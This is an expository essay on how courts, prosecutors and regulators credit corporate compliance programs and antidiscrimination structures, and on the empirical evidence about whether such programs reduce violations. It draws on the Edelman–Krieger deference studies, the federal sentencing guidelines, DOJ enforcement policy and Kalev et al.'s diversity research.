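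The study then modeled when deference occurred, treating each structure as a separate observation. Judges became more likely over the years to regard structures as relevant and to defer to them. They deferred most when the employee had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to judge something about the employer that no one can observe directly, most clearly its intent. Judges deferred more in disparate treatment cases than in cases about a hostile work environment, the usual form of harassment claim. This is surprising because an employer's policies are legally relevant to harassment, while no doctrine makes them directly relevant to intent. It suggests judges were doing more than following instructions from the Supreme Court. The comparison provides little evidence about *Faragher* and *Ellerth* in particular, however, because the sample ends about 18 months after those decisions.

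Krieger and colleagues used the same data to count the opinions in which the judge deferred to at least one structure. In the district courts, the share was between 20 and 30 percent in the 1970s and 1980s and passed 35 percent by 1999. In the circuit courts, they found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30 percent of opinions. These figures are seven-year moving averages, so they show the trend better than the level in any one year.

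### Problems with the count

By the end of the century, judges were deferring to at least one organizational structure in about a third of opinions. Krieger and colleagues count deference to any of 45 types of structure, including employee handbooks and discipline systems as well as antidiscrimination policies. The figure therefore does not measure how often judges accepted an antidiscrimination policy without examining it.

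The steep rise in the circuit courts is also less certain than it looks. The sample has 332 circuit court opinions over 35 years, fewer than ten a year on average, so a handful of rulings could noticeably change the share.

The results may also understate how often judges defer. The coders did not count deference where a judge had given a structure even minimal scrutiny, so Krieger and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

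Written opinions cover only a selected set of disputes, since most complaints to the EEOC never produce one, usually because the parties settle or the employee gives up. Krieger and colleagues reply that their claim concerns how judges reason, and that Westlaw tries to include every federal decision, even unpublished ones. They add that the sample misses employees whose lawyers talked them out of suing, so it probably understates the harm. The reply is convincing for the narrow claim about judges' opinions, but the sample can't show how compliance structures affect the much larger number of disputes that end earlier.

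A more serious difficulty is that American judges mostly rule on what the parties present. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the employee has to prove pretext. If the employer says it followed its layoff plan and the employee offers no evidence against the plan, a judge who accepts it without comment may simply be applying the burden of proof. The coders would probably have recorded this as deference. This objection doesn't apply to *Lacy* or *Leopold*, where the employees challenged the structure with evidence. Krieger and colleagues partly accept the point, since they urge employees' lawyers to investigate how structures operate and to show judges the defects. They believe many lawyers don't realize they need to do this in a disparate treatment case.

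The objection also applies to the rise in deference over time. If more suits were about dismissals in the 1990s than in the 1970s, more of them would have involved discipline policies, and judges would have had more structures to accept or reject. The rise could then reflect a change in the kinds of disputes that reached court as well as a change in how judges think.

### Whether employees lose because of it

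The 2011 article did not ask who won. Krieger and colleagues took up that question with a model of the chance p that the employee wins at least something:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁D + b₂A + b₃I + controls

D is the number of structures the judge deferred to, A the number the judge examined and found adequate, and I the number the judge examined and found inadequate. The controls include the employee's race, sex and occupation, the type of claim, the year, and who had won in the lower court. A "win" means winning at that stage of the case, so an employee who defeats the employer's request to end the case before trial counts as a winner even if she later loses at trial.

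| What the judge did with one additional structure | Coefficient | Effect on the employee's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | −1.10 | multiplied by 0.33 |
| Examined it and found it adequate | −1.19 | multiplied by 0.30 |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 4.23 | multiplied by about 69 |

Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. One instance of judicial deference would lower an employee's chance of doing so from 43 percent to about 20 percent. A compliance structure that the judge had not examined hurt the employee almost as much as one that the judge had examined and approved.

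Plaintiffs unsurprisingly lose more often when judges defer to an employer's compliance structures, since deferring means treating a structure as a sign that the employer did not discriminate. A judge who has already decided that a claim is weak may also mention the company's procedures to round out the opinion. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe a judge's reasoning and so can't determine whether the deference or the decision came first, but they offer several reasons to doubt that judges mainly use structures to justify decisions they have already made.

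- The association stays the same after they control for how conservative the judge is. It also holds among opinions by the same judge, so no stable trait of the judge explains it.
- It is stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favor employees. In the model, one instance of deference multiplies the employee's odds by about 0.2 before a fairly liberal judge and 0.5 before a fairly conservative one.
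- It is just as strong in 450 opinions on employers' motions for summary judgment in disparate treatment cases. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial, and a judge deciding such a motion may not draw inferences against the employee. Krieger and colleagues think it unlikely that judges would knowingly break this rule to disguise a decision made on other grounds.

These checks are good evidence against the idea that conservative judges were using compliance structures as an excuse. They are weaker evidence that deference causes employees to lose, because none of them measures how strong each employee's case was. Any judge, liberal or conservative, will see both strong and weak claims and may cite the company's procedures mostly in the weak ones. The difference between liberal and conservative judges is also only modestly significant in the full sample, and it is not significant among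 the 450 summary judgment opinions.

Experiments avoid the problem of case strength because the researchers decide what participants read. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Cheryl Kaiser and others, in which white and male participants read descriptions of hypothetical organizations. Participants considered an organization fairer to minorities and women if it had diversity structures, even when the description showed that it had disadvantaged those groups. This supports the proposed mechanism, although participants reading a short description have less information than a judge and don't hear a lawyer argue the other side.

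Krieger and colleagues also argue that their theory doesn't depend on the direction of causation. Whatever persuaded the judge, employers learn from the published opinion that a structure helped the company win, and later judges can cite the opinion. This is a fair defense of legal endogeneity, a claim about what the law comes to mean. It gives less support to the claim in the article's title that employees lose when "best practices" win, and the size of that loss remains uncertain.

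### Wal-Mart and later decisions

The most prominent later case is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). Female employees sued the retailer on behalf of about 1.5 million women, alleging that it let local managers decide pay and promotions and that these managers favored men. To sue as a single class, the women had to show that their claims shared a common question. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that they had not shown this.

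Justice Antonin Scalia noted in the majority opinion that Wal-Mart's announced policy forbade sex discrimination. He reasoned that most managers left to themselves would use neutral criteria, and that "surely most managers in a corporation that forbids sex discrimination" would. He did not examine whether the policy influenced managers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in dissent that women held 70 percent of the hourly jobs but only 33 percent of management positions.

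The Supreme Court's passage in *Dukes* matches the reasoning that Edelman describes. It is better evidence that the justices found the inference natural than that the inference decided the case. The majority's main argument was that millions of separate decisions by different managers had no common cause that a court could examine at once, and that argument would work even for a company with no policy. The Court also wasn't deciding whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

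Courts have since shown that they can require more than a written policy. In *Minarsky v. Susquehanna County* (2018), a part-time secretary in Pennsylvania said that her supervisor had harassed her for years. The county had a written policy and she had not reported him, so the trial judge ruled for the county under the *Faragher* defense. An appeals court reversed, reasoning that a jury could doubt the policy was working because the county had already reprimanded the supervisor twice over his behavior toward other women. A jury could also find that her fear of losing her job made her silence reasonable.

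Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, also questioned the *McDonnell Douglas* framework in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). If the framework were replaced, judges would still have to infer motives from circumstances, so they would still be tempted to rely on compliance structures.

### When deference is a mistake

The evidence that judges often defer to compliance structures is fairly strong, but the two studies of federal opinions can't directly show whether judges are wrong to do so. The coders recorded whether judges examined a structure and had no way to check whether it worked. A judge who accepts an excellent grievance procedure without examining it has deferred but may still have reached the right result.

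On average, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion without examining them, examined and approved 0.22, and examined and rejected 0.20. Nearly half of the structures they examined failed. The unexamined ones were probably better on average, since employees have most reason to attack a structure that is obviously defective. But unless they were much better, judges probably accepted a fair number that would have failed examination.

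The value of a structure as evidence also depends on who has one. By Bayes' rule, learning that an employer has a structure should change the odds that it discriminated as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(structure, if it discriminated) / P(structure, if it did not)

Judges relied more on compliance structures over the decades in which the structures spread, even though a structure becomes weaker evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate as it becomes standard. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 20 percent of employers who don't discriminate have a grievance procedure in an early period, and 10 percent of those who do. Learning that an employer has one should cut the odds of discrimination in half. If the procedure then spreads until 98 percent of the first group and 96 percent of the second have it, learning that an employer has one should lower the odds by only about 2 percent.

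In the second period, not having the procedure becomes a worse sign, because an employer without it is twice as likely to come from the group that discriminates. This gives every employer a reason to adopt the procedure, even those who see no other use for it. Krawiec similarly argues that because the law treats companies without such structures harshly, even a company truly committed to obeying the law has to spend money on additional ones, whether or not they do any good.

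An effective compliance structure deserves more credit in harassment cases than in disparate treatment cases, which are about intent. The *Faragher* defense depends on whether the employer took reasonable care, and an effective complaint procedure is a large part of reasonable care. Giving employers credit for such a procedure also gives others a reason to build one. In a disparate treatment case, the court has to decide why a particular manager made a particular decision. A good procedure makes discrimination less likely, but it won't prevent every discriminatory decision, and an employee harmed by one should not lose because the procedure usually works.

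Some legal scholars want courts to reward good structures more deliberately. Susan Sturm and Orly Lobel, for example, have argued that courts should encourage employers to develop their own training, reporting channels and monitoring, because only punishing violations does little to prevent subtle bias. Krieger and colleagues respond that judges would have to distinguish working structures from empty ones, and have so far shown little ability or inclination to do so. They propose, more modestly, that judges let employees obtain records of how a structure operated in other cases, and ask whether any evidence shows that it reduces discrimination.

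Judges have reason to be wary of evaluating a company's procedures, which would make lawsuits slower and more expensive. Title VII forbids discrimination, and an employer can run its personnel system badly without discriminating against anyone. But a judge who doesn't want to evaluate the procedures can also decline to count them in the company's favor. In *Grubb*, the appeals court could have given the unused grievance procedure no weight and decided the case on the evidence about the layoff.

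## Why prosecutors and regulators reward programs they cannot easily check

Since 1991, written federal policy in American criminal law has been to reward companies for their compliance programs. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do even if its managers prohibited it, but if it has an effective program, it may pay a smaller fine, and prosecutors may decide not to charge it. These reductions in liability, charges or penalties are called compliance credit.

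*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) describes how the U.S. Sentencing Commission came to reward compliance programs. Congress created the Commission in 1984 to write sentencing rules for federal judges, partly out of concern that companies could write off small fines as a cost of doing business. The Commission's 1986 draft offered two ways to set corporate fines, one emphasizing blame and ability to pay and the other emphasizing harm and the odds of detection. Witnesses at hearings on a 1988 discussion paper were the first to suggest leniency for companies with compliance programs, and the Commission took up the idea.

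### How a program lowers a fine

The current rules are in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). To have an effective program, an organization must try diligently to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages obeying the law. At a minimum, it needs

- standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
- a board that oversees the program, a senior person responsible for it, and staff with adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board;
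- reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority;
- training for everyone from the board down;
- monitoring, periodic evaluation, and a way for employees to report crimes without fear of retaliation;
- incentives to follow the program and discipline for those who don't;
- a reasonable response to any crime it detects, including changes to the program.

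The organization must also periodically assess which crimes it is most at risk of committing. A company can produce documents for everything on this list, but documents alone can't show that employees trust the reporting line or that the board pays attention. An offense doesn't by itself prove the program was ineffective, but repeated similar misconduct counts against it.

Under a note to the rules, failing to follow "applicable industry practice" also weighs against finding a program effective. Whether a program counts as effective therefore depends partly on what other companies already do, so the rules come close to building in legal endogeneity.

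To calculate a fine, the court starts with the largest of three figures: the company's gain from the offense, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and an amount from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense. The court then works out a culpability score, starting from 5 points. It adds as many as 5 more if people in authority took part in the offense or tolerated it, with more points for larger organizations. It can also add points for past misconduct, violating a court order or obstructing justice.

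An effective program takes off 3 points. Accepting responsibility takes off 1 point, 2 points if the company also cooperates fully, and 5 points if it also reported the offense promptly, before an investigation was imminent.

The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier for the base fine. For scores from 1 to 10, the minimum is 0.2 times the score and the maximum is twice the minimum. For a score of zero or less, the minimum is 0.05 and the maximum is 0.2.

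Suppose employees of a 6,000-person company commit a crime at offense level 28, for which the table gives $10 million, and the gain and loss from the crime are both smaller than that.

| Situation | Score | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|
| Junior employees only, no effective program | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Junior employees only, effective program | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Junior employees only, no effective program, full cooperation | 3 | $6 million to $12 million |
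| Junior employees only, effective program, full cooperation | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| A senior executive took part, full cooperation | 8 | $16 million to $32 million |

The program cuts the fine by 60 percent if the company doesn't cooperate, and by more than 80 percent if it does. It doesn't reduce what the company owes its victims. The dollar amounts in the table are due to rise for offenses committed from November 1, 2026. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) calculated that $1.00 in 2014 was equivalent to $1.36 in 2025, and the new amounts will reflect that inflation, with rounding.

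The last row assumes no deduction for a program because a company usually can't get one if a senior executive took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. It still can if the compliance staff report directly to the board, the program found the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported it promptly, and no one who runs the program was involved. A company also loses the deduction if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it.

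### Eleven deductions in thirty years

Courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. According to Grilli and colleagues, 11 of them received the deduction for an effective program. Courts applied the fine rules to only 2,421 of the organizations, because the rules exclude environmental crimes and several other types, and courts can skip them for companies that can't pay. Even among those 2,421, which is the fairer comparison, only about 0.5 percent received the deduction.

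Most of the sentenced organizations had no program to evaluate. About 70 percent had fewer than 50 employees, and where this information was available, almost 90 percent had no compliance program. Courts also found that people in authority had taken part in or tolerated the offense in 58 percent of the cases under the fine rules. Such involvement often rules out the deduction or makes it harder to get.

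But even among the 398 organizations that had a program, only 11 got credit for it. The fine rules didn't apply to some of the 398, and the review doesn't give judges' reasons for denying credit to the others, so the figures don't establish that judges examined hundreds of programs and found nearly all of them inadequate. The court files don't fully describe the 11 programs that earned credit, so the review also can't show what was good about them. Six of the 11 organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and none had reported its own offense.

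More importantly, the review covers only organizations that prosecutors charged and courts convicted. Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective program may contribute to being prosecuted. Good programs may prevent crimes, or prosecutors may be more lenient toward companies that have programs, and the sentencing data can't separate the two explanations. Laufer noted in 1999 that large public companies were usually spared conviction and faced civil or administrative proceedings instead, while small private businesses made up more than 95 percent of corporate convictions. If that pattern has persisted, the companies with the most elaborate programs rarely reach the point where a judge would apply the deduction.

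### Charging and settlement

A prosecutor can offer a company much more than a judge can. The deduction for having a compliance program only reduces a fine, while a decision not to charge spares the company a conviction, which can drive away customers and threaten its survival. Prosecutors can also defer prosecution by filing charges and dropping them later if the company keeps to an agreement. They seldom have to explain to a judge why they thought a program was good.

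The Justice Department announced in 1999 that prosecutors would consider compliance programs when deciding whether to charge a company. Other agencies have similar policies. Since 2001, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission has considered a company's self-policing when deciding whether to take enforcement action.

The department's main guidance on judging programs dates from 2017. The version in use in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*, was the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). It has prosecutors ask three questions:

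1. Is the program well designed? Prosecutors look at how the company assessed its risks, and at its policies, training and reporting channels.
2. Does the program have enough resources and power to function effectively? This covers the commitment of senior managers, the independence of the compliance staff, and whether pay and discipline support the program.
3. Does the program work in practice? Here prosecutors look at how the company tests the program, investigates misconduct and corrects its causes.

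Under the 2024 update, prosecutors also assess how companies manage the risks of new technology, including the misuse of artificial intelligence, as a department official explained in a speech in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*.

Prosecutors can judge much of a program's design by reading what the company gives them. Its resources and power are harder to judge, but budgets, reporting lines and interviews help. The hardest question is whether the program works, which is what separates a substantive program from a cosmetic one. Prosecutors usually arrive after the program has failed at least once, and they have to estimate how many other violations it prevented.

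The sentencing deduction requires an effective program at the time of the offense. Under the Justice Department's charging principles, prosecutors consider the program both at that time and when they decide on charges, along with any efforts to improve it. A company can therefore gain credit for a program it built after the government started investigating. This gives it a reason to fix what went wrong, but a program that is a few months old has little record to check. At a March 2026 conference, Marnee Rand of the department said companies should begin improvements as soon as the facts emerge rather than wait for settlement talks.

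The most important recent change came on March 10, 2026, when the Justice Department released its first corporate criminal enforcement policy to cover all its divisions, with an exception for antitrust cases. DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) traces the policy to a commitment Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche made in December 2025. Much of the policy follows one from May 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

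Under the new policy, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem promptly, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply (Manatt's *DOJ's First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* summarizes the terms). Correcting the problem still includes having an effective compliance program suited to the company's risks, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. But a company must also disclose its misconduct to get the best outcome, and prosecutors can verify disclosure much more easily than they can verify that a compliance program works.

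### The law as an incomplete contract

Krawiec explains the spread of weak programs by comparing law to an incomplete contract. The parties to a contract can't foresee everything, so they leave gaps to fill later. For example, a contract to build a house may call for "suitable" insulation without naming a material. Once work begins, the builder knows more than the owner about what is behind the walls, and can choose something cheap and call it suitable.

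In Krawiec's view, a vague law leaves similar gaps, which people fill as they carry out and enforce it. The sentencing rules call for a "generally effective" program, and somebody has to decide what that means for a particular company. Companies and their professional advisers, including lawyers, have the most at stake. Krawiec criticizes scholars who want regulators to work cooperatively with the groups they regulate. She thinks these scholars describe well how legal rules develop, but underestimate how much companies and their advisers can exploit the way the rules are carried out and enforced. She doesn't claim that cooperative regulation always fails.

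The history of the sentencing rules partly supports her argument. In 2002 and 2003, a 15-member group of industry representatives, scholars, and experts in compliance and business ethics advised the Commission on revising the definition of an effective program. Compliance professionals also commented on the 2010 revision. But the 2004 revision made the requirements stricter, for example by requiring training for top management, so these professionals don't seem to have weakened the written rules. Their interests may differ from their employers' here, since stricter requirements create more work for compliance experts.

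In *Organizational Misconduct*, Krawiec gives two reasons why a company might want a compliance program that doesn't work. Breaking the law may be profitable for the company, if penalties are low or detection is unlikely, or only for its managers, who collect the bonuses while shareholders bear most of the losses. Since courts and agencies can't easily tell such a program from a good one, Krawiec concludes that any system that bases liability on compliance structures is likely to fail. She predicts too little deterrence and too much spending on those structures.

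### A worked illustration

The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real company. Suppose a company would face $100 million in liability for a violation. The probability that it will have to pay is 10 percent, or 4 percent if it has a substantive program. A substantive program costs $5 million. A cosmetic program costs $1 million and leaves the probability at 10 percent. The company's expected cost is

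cost of program + probability × liability × (1 − credit)

| Choice | No credit | 60 percent credit for any program |
|---|---|---|
| No program | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cosmetic program | $11 million | $5 million |
| Substantive program | $9 million | $6.6 million |

Without credit, the company does best with a substantive program, and a cosmetic one wastes money. With a 60 percent credit for any program, the cosmetic program becomes the cheapest choice. The credit, which was meant to encourage compliance, raises the probability of a punishable violation from 4 percent to 10 percent. A credit of this size is realistic, since the sentencing deduction also takes 60 percent off the fine of a company that doesn't cooperate.

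The regulator doesn't have to be very good at spotting cosmetic programs to reverse this. Let q be the probability that it sees through a cosmetic program and refuses credit. The expected cost of the cosmetic program, in millions of dollars, is then

1 + 0.10 × (100 − 60 × (1 − q)) = 5 + 6q

This is more than the $6.6 million for a substantive program if q is greater than 1.6/6, or about 27 percent.

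That result is encouraging for defenders of credit, but it assumes the regulator never refuses credit to a substantive program. If the regulator refuses credit to one in five substantive programs, it has to catch about 35 percent of the cosmetic ones. The threshold also rises if substantive programs cost more.

The illustration also shows why Krawiec expects too much spending. Consider a company whose managers already keep the probability at 4 percent without a formal program. Its expected cost is $4 million. If it buys the $1 million cosmetic program, the credit lowers its expected cost to $2.6 million. It will therefore buy the program, even though the program prevents no violations.

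Credit can't make up for weak enforcement, either. Suppose the chance of having to pay falls by half, to 5 percent without a substantive program and 2 percent with one. If no program earns credit, the company does best with no program, at an expected cost of $5 million, against $7 million with a substantive one. If any program earns credit, it does best with a cosmetic one.

A violation is itself evidence that a program may be cosmetic, because companies with cosmetic programs have more violations. This evidence is available in every case, since regulators consider giving credit only after a violation has come to light. If the companies in the illustration were split evenly between the two kinds of program, about 71 percent of those caught (10 of every 14) would have a cosmetic one. The sentencing rules are right that one offense doesn't prove a program is ineffective, but the offense should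 make a prosecutor more doubtful than the company's documents alone would.

### Moral hazard

The moral hazard that Laufer described can affect even a company that started with a good program. In the illustration, lowering the probability by one percentage point saves the company $1 million without credit but only $400,000 with it. A substantive program lowers the probability by six points and costs $4 million more than a cosmetic one. Those six points save $6 million without credit, which justifies the extra cost, but only $2.4 million with it.

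Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss, and regulators can limit it by giving less credit for compliance programs. In the illustration, the substantive program stays cheaper than the cosmetic one as long as the credit is below one third, even if the regulator can't tell them apart at all.

The table of fines above also shows that companies have a strong reason to shift blame onto junior employees, as Laufer warned. A cooperative company with an effective program pays at most $2 million if only junior employees were involved, but at least $16 million if a senior executive took part. This gap also gives senior managers a reason not to learn too much about what their subordinates are doing. The rules address this by treating deliberate ignorance like participation, but deliberate ignorance is difficult to prove.

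The data in Grilli and colleagues' review are consistent with Laufer's worry. About 73 percent of the individuals charged alongside organizations in fiscal year 2000 held high-level positions, compared with about 26 percent in 2021, though the share fluctuated considerably in between. This doesn't establish that companies shifted blame onto their employees, because the mix of companies and crimes also changed, and in a small company the person who committed the crime is often the owner.

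Moral hazard is less of a problem if careless companies lose their credit. The sentencing deduction requires an effective program at the time of the offense, so a company that lets its program decline should not get it. But the threat of losing the deduction works only if someone can tell that the program has declined, which is hard to check.

### Why give credit at all

In the illustration, the company would have chosen a substantive program without any credit, so the credit could only do harm. That would change if the substantive program cost $7 million instead of $5 million. Without credit, the company's expected cost would then be $11 million with a substantive program and $10 million if it did nothing. A 60 percent credit given only to substantive programs would lower the $11 million to $8.6 million, and the company would adopt one. But the regulator could get the same result by raising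 the liability above about $117 million, so it is not obvious why it should use a credit instead.

Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman answered this question in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), which Krawiec lists among the articles that favor the sentencing credit. They considered strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' crimes no matter how hard it tried to stop them. This rule gives the company a reason to prevent crimes, but it can discourage it from looking for them. An internal audit deters employees by making them more likely to get caught, but it also produces evidence the government can use against the company.

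Suppose employees commit ten violations a year, the government discovers 10 percent of them, and each discovered violation costs the company $10 million. The company's expected liability is $10 million a year. An audit would reduce the violations to four, but the government would discover half of those because the audit leaves a record, so expected liability would double to $20 million. The company would therefore be better off without the audit, even though it would prevent most of the violations.

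Raising the fine doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the audit more expensive to the company in the same proportion. A 60 percent credit for conducting audits would bring a company's expected liability down to $8 million, so an audit that cost less than $2 million would be worth conducting. The main illustration left this problem out by assuming that a good program lowers the company's chance of having to pay. That is true only if the program prevents more liability than it exposes, which probably varies by type of crime. A training course creates little evidence against the company, for instance, while a search of employees' emails can create a lot.

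Arlen and Kraakman's argument is the best reason for compliance credit, but it doesn't support crediting every part of a program. A company needs protection from the legal risks of searching for violations, investigating them and reporting what it finds, but it hardly needs protection from the legal risks of having a code of conduct. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favored mixed systems, in which every company pays something for its employees' crimes, but one that fails to monitor, report or cooperate pays much more.

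Prosecutors also have less theoretical reasons to give credit. Convicting a large company can hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. A company that hopes for leniency will often investigate itself at its own expense and hand over the results. And many people think it unfair to punish a company in full for a crime it made a serious effort to prevent. These reasons help explain why prosecutors value having programs to reward, even when they can't be sure how good a particular program is.

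### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to improve the checking. By 2022, the Justice Department's Fraud Section had a specialized unit that included former compliance and defense attorneys. If the 27 percent in the illustration is roughly right, experts like these might detect enough cosmetic programs to make a difference. That is hopeful, since no one has published a measure of how often prosecutors detect them. Judges who apply the sentencing deduction have no such unit of their own.

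A regulator can also increase the penalty for faking a program. If a company in the illustration paid an extra $60 million whenever the regulator exposed its program as cosmetic, the regulator would need to expose only about 13 percent of cosmetic programs. But regulators will sometimes mistake an honest but clumsy program for a fake, and small companies with few records would be most at risk.

Abolishing credit would fully answer Krawiec's objection, since companies would gain nothing from a cosmetic program, but it would also bring back the problem Arlen and Kraakman identified. Laufer sought a solution in changing discretionary policies and moving beyond the rhetoric of "effective" compliance.

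A fourth approach is to reward companies for disclosing violations rather than for having programs. The 2026 enforcement policy moves in this direction, and the sentencing rules already take off up to 5 points for reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility, compared with 3 for a program. Disclosure is much harder to fake than a program, and because a company can't report a violation it hasn't found, rewarding disclosure indirectly rewards detection.

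A reduced penalty may not be enough to persuade a company to disclose a violation. If liability is $100 million and the company expects a 10 percent chance of being caught, staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million. If it discloses and receives a 60 percent credit, it will certainly pay $40 million. The credit would have to exceed 90 percent for disclosure to cost less than silence. This may be why the 2026 policy offers companies the prospect of no prosecution at all, and why only 1.5 percent of the companies that courts sentenced under the fine rules had earned the 5-point reduction. That share may also be low because companies that disclosed avoided conviction.

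A credit that large reduces the incentive to prevent violations. Arlen and Kraakman's mixed system avoids some of this conflict by raising the penalty for companies that stay silent, so that those that disclose can still pay a substantial amount. In the example, if the penalty for silence were $500 million, silence would cost an expected $50 million, and a company would prefer to disclose and pay $40 million. But many companies could not pay $500 million, and prosecutors who worry about destroying a company may be reluctant to ask for it.

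## Whether compliance structures change behavior

Giving companies credit for compliance programs makes sense only if the programs reduce violations. The legal scholar Frank Bowman, who studied how the sentencing guidelines reward such programs, wrote in *Drifting Down the Dnieper with Prince Potemkin* of a "paucity of evidence" that the programs prevent corporate crime. Most of the better studies come from workplace safety, employment and pollution, where American companies must file regular reports or undergo government inspections.

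These studies are hard to do well. Companies choose whether to have a program, so those with one may have differed from the others all along. Violations also enter the record only when someone finds them, so a program that uncovers them can make a company's record look worse while its conduct improves, as in Arlen and Kraakman's argument about audits.

### Ethics programs and safety violations

In *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002), Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers tested the assumption behind the sentencing guidelines. They asked whether companies with more developed ethics programs, including codes and training, committed fewer violations of federal workplace safety rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces these rules and publishes its inspectors' findings.

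The researchers found no reduction in violations. Ethics programs were even associated with more willful and repeat violations, which carry the highest penalties. This may mean that some companies use the programs to hide misconduct. Krawiec drew on early studies like this one when she argued that the law should stop rewarding compliance structures.

The study can't establish whether compliance programs change behavior, because violations may have led companies to adopt them. A company that OSHA has cited several times has good reason to write a code and start training. Suppose 100 companies with poor safety practices commit 8 violations a year each, and 100 with good practices commit 2. After some citations, 60 of the poor performers and 20 of the good ones adopt a program that cuts their violations by a quarter. The adopters would then average about 4.9 violations a year and the other companies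 4, even though the program reduced violations.

| | Companies | Average violations per year |
|---|---|---|
| With a program | 80 | 4.9 |
| Without a program | 120 | 4.0 |

The companies with programs look worse even though the programs helped every one of them. A researcher with only these averages would conclude that the programs did harm.

The legal definitions make this problem worse for willful and repeat violations. OSHA can call a violation "repeat" only if it has cited the employer for something similar before, so every employer with a repeat violation already had a reason to adopt a program. A violation is "willful" if the employer committed it knowingly or with plain indifference to the rules. An employer that has trained its managers in those rules can hardly claim ignorance, so an inspector may call its violation willful and treat the same violation by an employer without such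 training as a mistake.

An ethics program may also have little to do with safety. Many codes mainly cover topics like bribery and conflicts of interest, and training on those wouldn't lead a company to install machine guards. McKendall and colleagues found that companies with declining profits had more violations, which suggests that money for equipment and maintenance may matter more than an ethics program.

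The result still weakens the case for treating an ethics program as evidence of good conduct. A judge or prosecutor who does so is relying on the same comparison the researchers made between companies with and without programs, and in the researchers' data, companies with programs did no better. Determining whether the programs caused any harm would require data on the same companies before and after they adopted one.

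### Diversity programs in 708 workplaces

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) draws on the yearly reports that private employers with more than 100 workers, and many smaller federal contractors, file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. These reports give the race and sex of employees in nine broad job categories. The study combines reports from 1971 to 2002 with interviews in which a manager at each workplace was asked when it had adopted each of seven diversity programs. Two-thirds of the workplaces approached took part, and 708 had complete enough data to analyze, with a median of 25 years each.

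The study measured the share p of managers who belonged to a given group, such as black women, one year later than the other variables. In simplified form, the model was

log(p / (1 − p)) = workplace effect + year effect + b × program + controls

The workplace effect removes anything about an employer that stays the same, such as its industry or a long-standing commitment to diversity. The year effect removes changes that affected all employers, such as a shift in public opinion. The coefficient b then measures how the managers at a workplace changed after it adopted the program, relative to other workplaces in the same years. The controls include the employer's size, its experience with lawsuits, and the makeup of the labor force it hired from.

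The table converts the study's coefficients into changes in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. A dash means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
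| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity ratings for managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −6% | – |

Committees, full-time staff and affirmative action plans had the broadest positive results. Kalev and colleagues group them together because each makes a particular person or group responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan, for example, sets yearly goals based on the local labor market, and federal rules require contractors to put an official with real authority in charge of it. The researchers draw on the theory of decoupling to argue that managers with production quotas and budgets to meet will neglect diversity if everyone shares responsibility for it but it is nobody's main job.

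Training did much worse even though employers had carried it out, which fits Bromley and Powell's concept of means–ends decoupling. It was mandatory at 70 percent of the workplaces that trained their managers, and nearly all of them used live instructors. By 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had training, while only 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff. Committees were also cheap, since they required no new employees or consultants.

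Even the best results were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that created a committee, the estimated share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, or one more for every 250 managers. The share who were white women rose from 23 to about 26 percent, or roughly one more for every 31.

In the same study, each of the four weaker programs did better at workplaces that had assigned responsibility to someone, but only for one group. Training and diversity ratings did more for white women, mentoring for black women and networking for black men. Four of the twelve combinations of program and group clearly improved, which is more than chance alone would usually produce but not a uniform pattern.

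### Pressure from outside the firm

Federal contractors had to write affirmative action plans, but becoming a contractor didn't by itself raise the share of women or black men in management. The shares of white women and black men did rise after compliance reviews, which officials had carried out at about a third of the contractors. After a review, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 8 percent, and so did the odds that a manager was a black man. After a workplace's first discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose 15 percent for white women and by smaller amounts for black women and black men.

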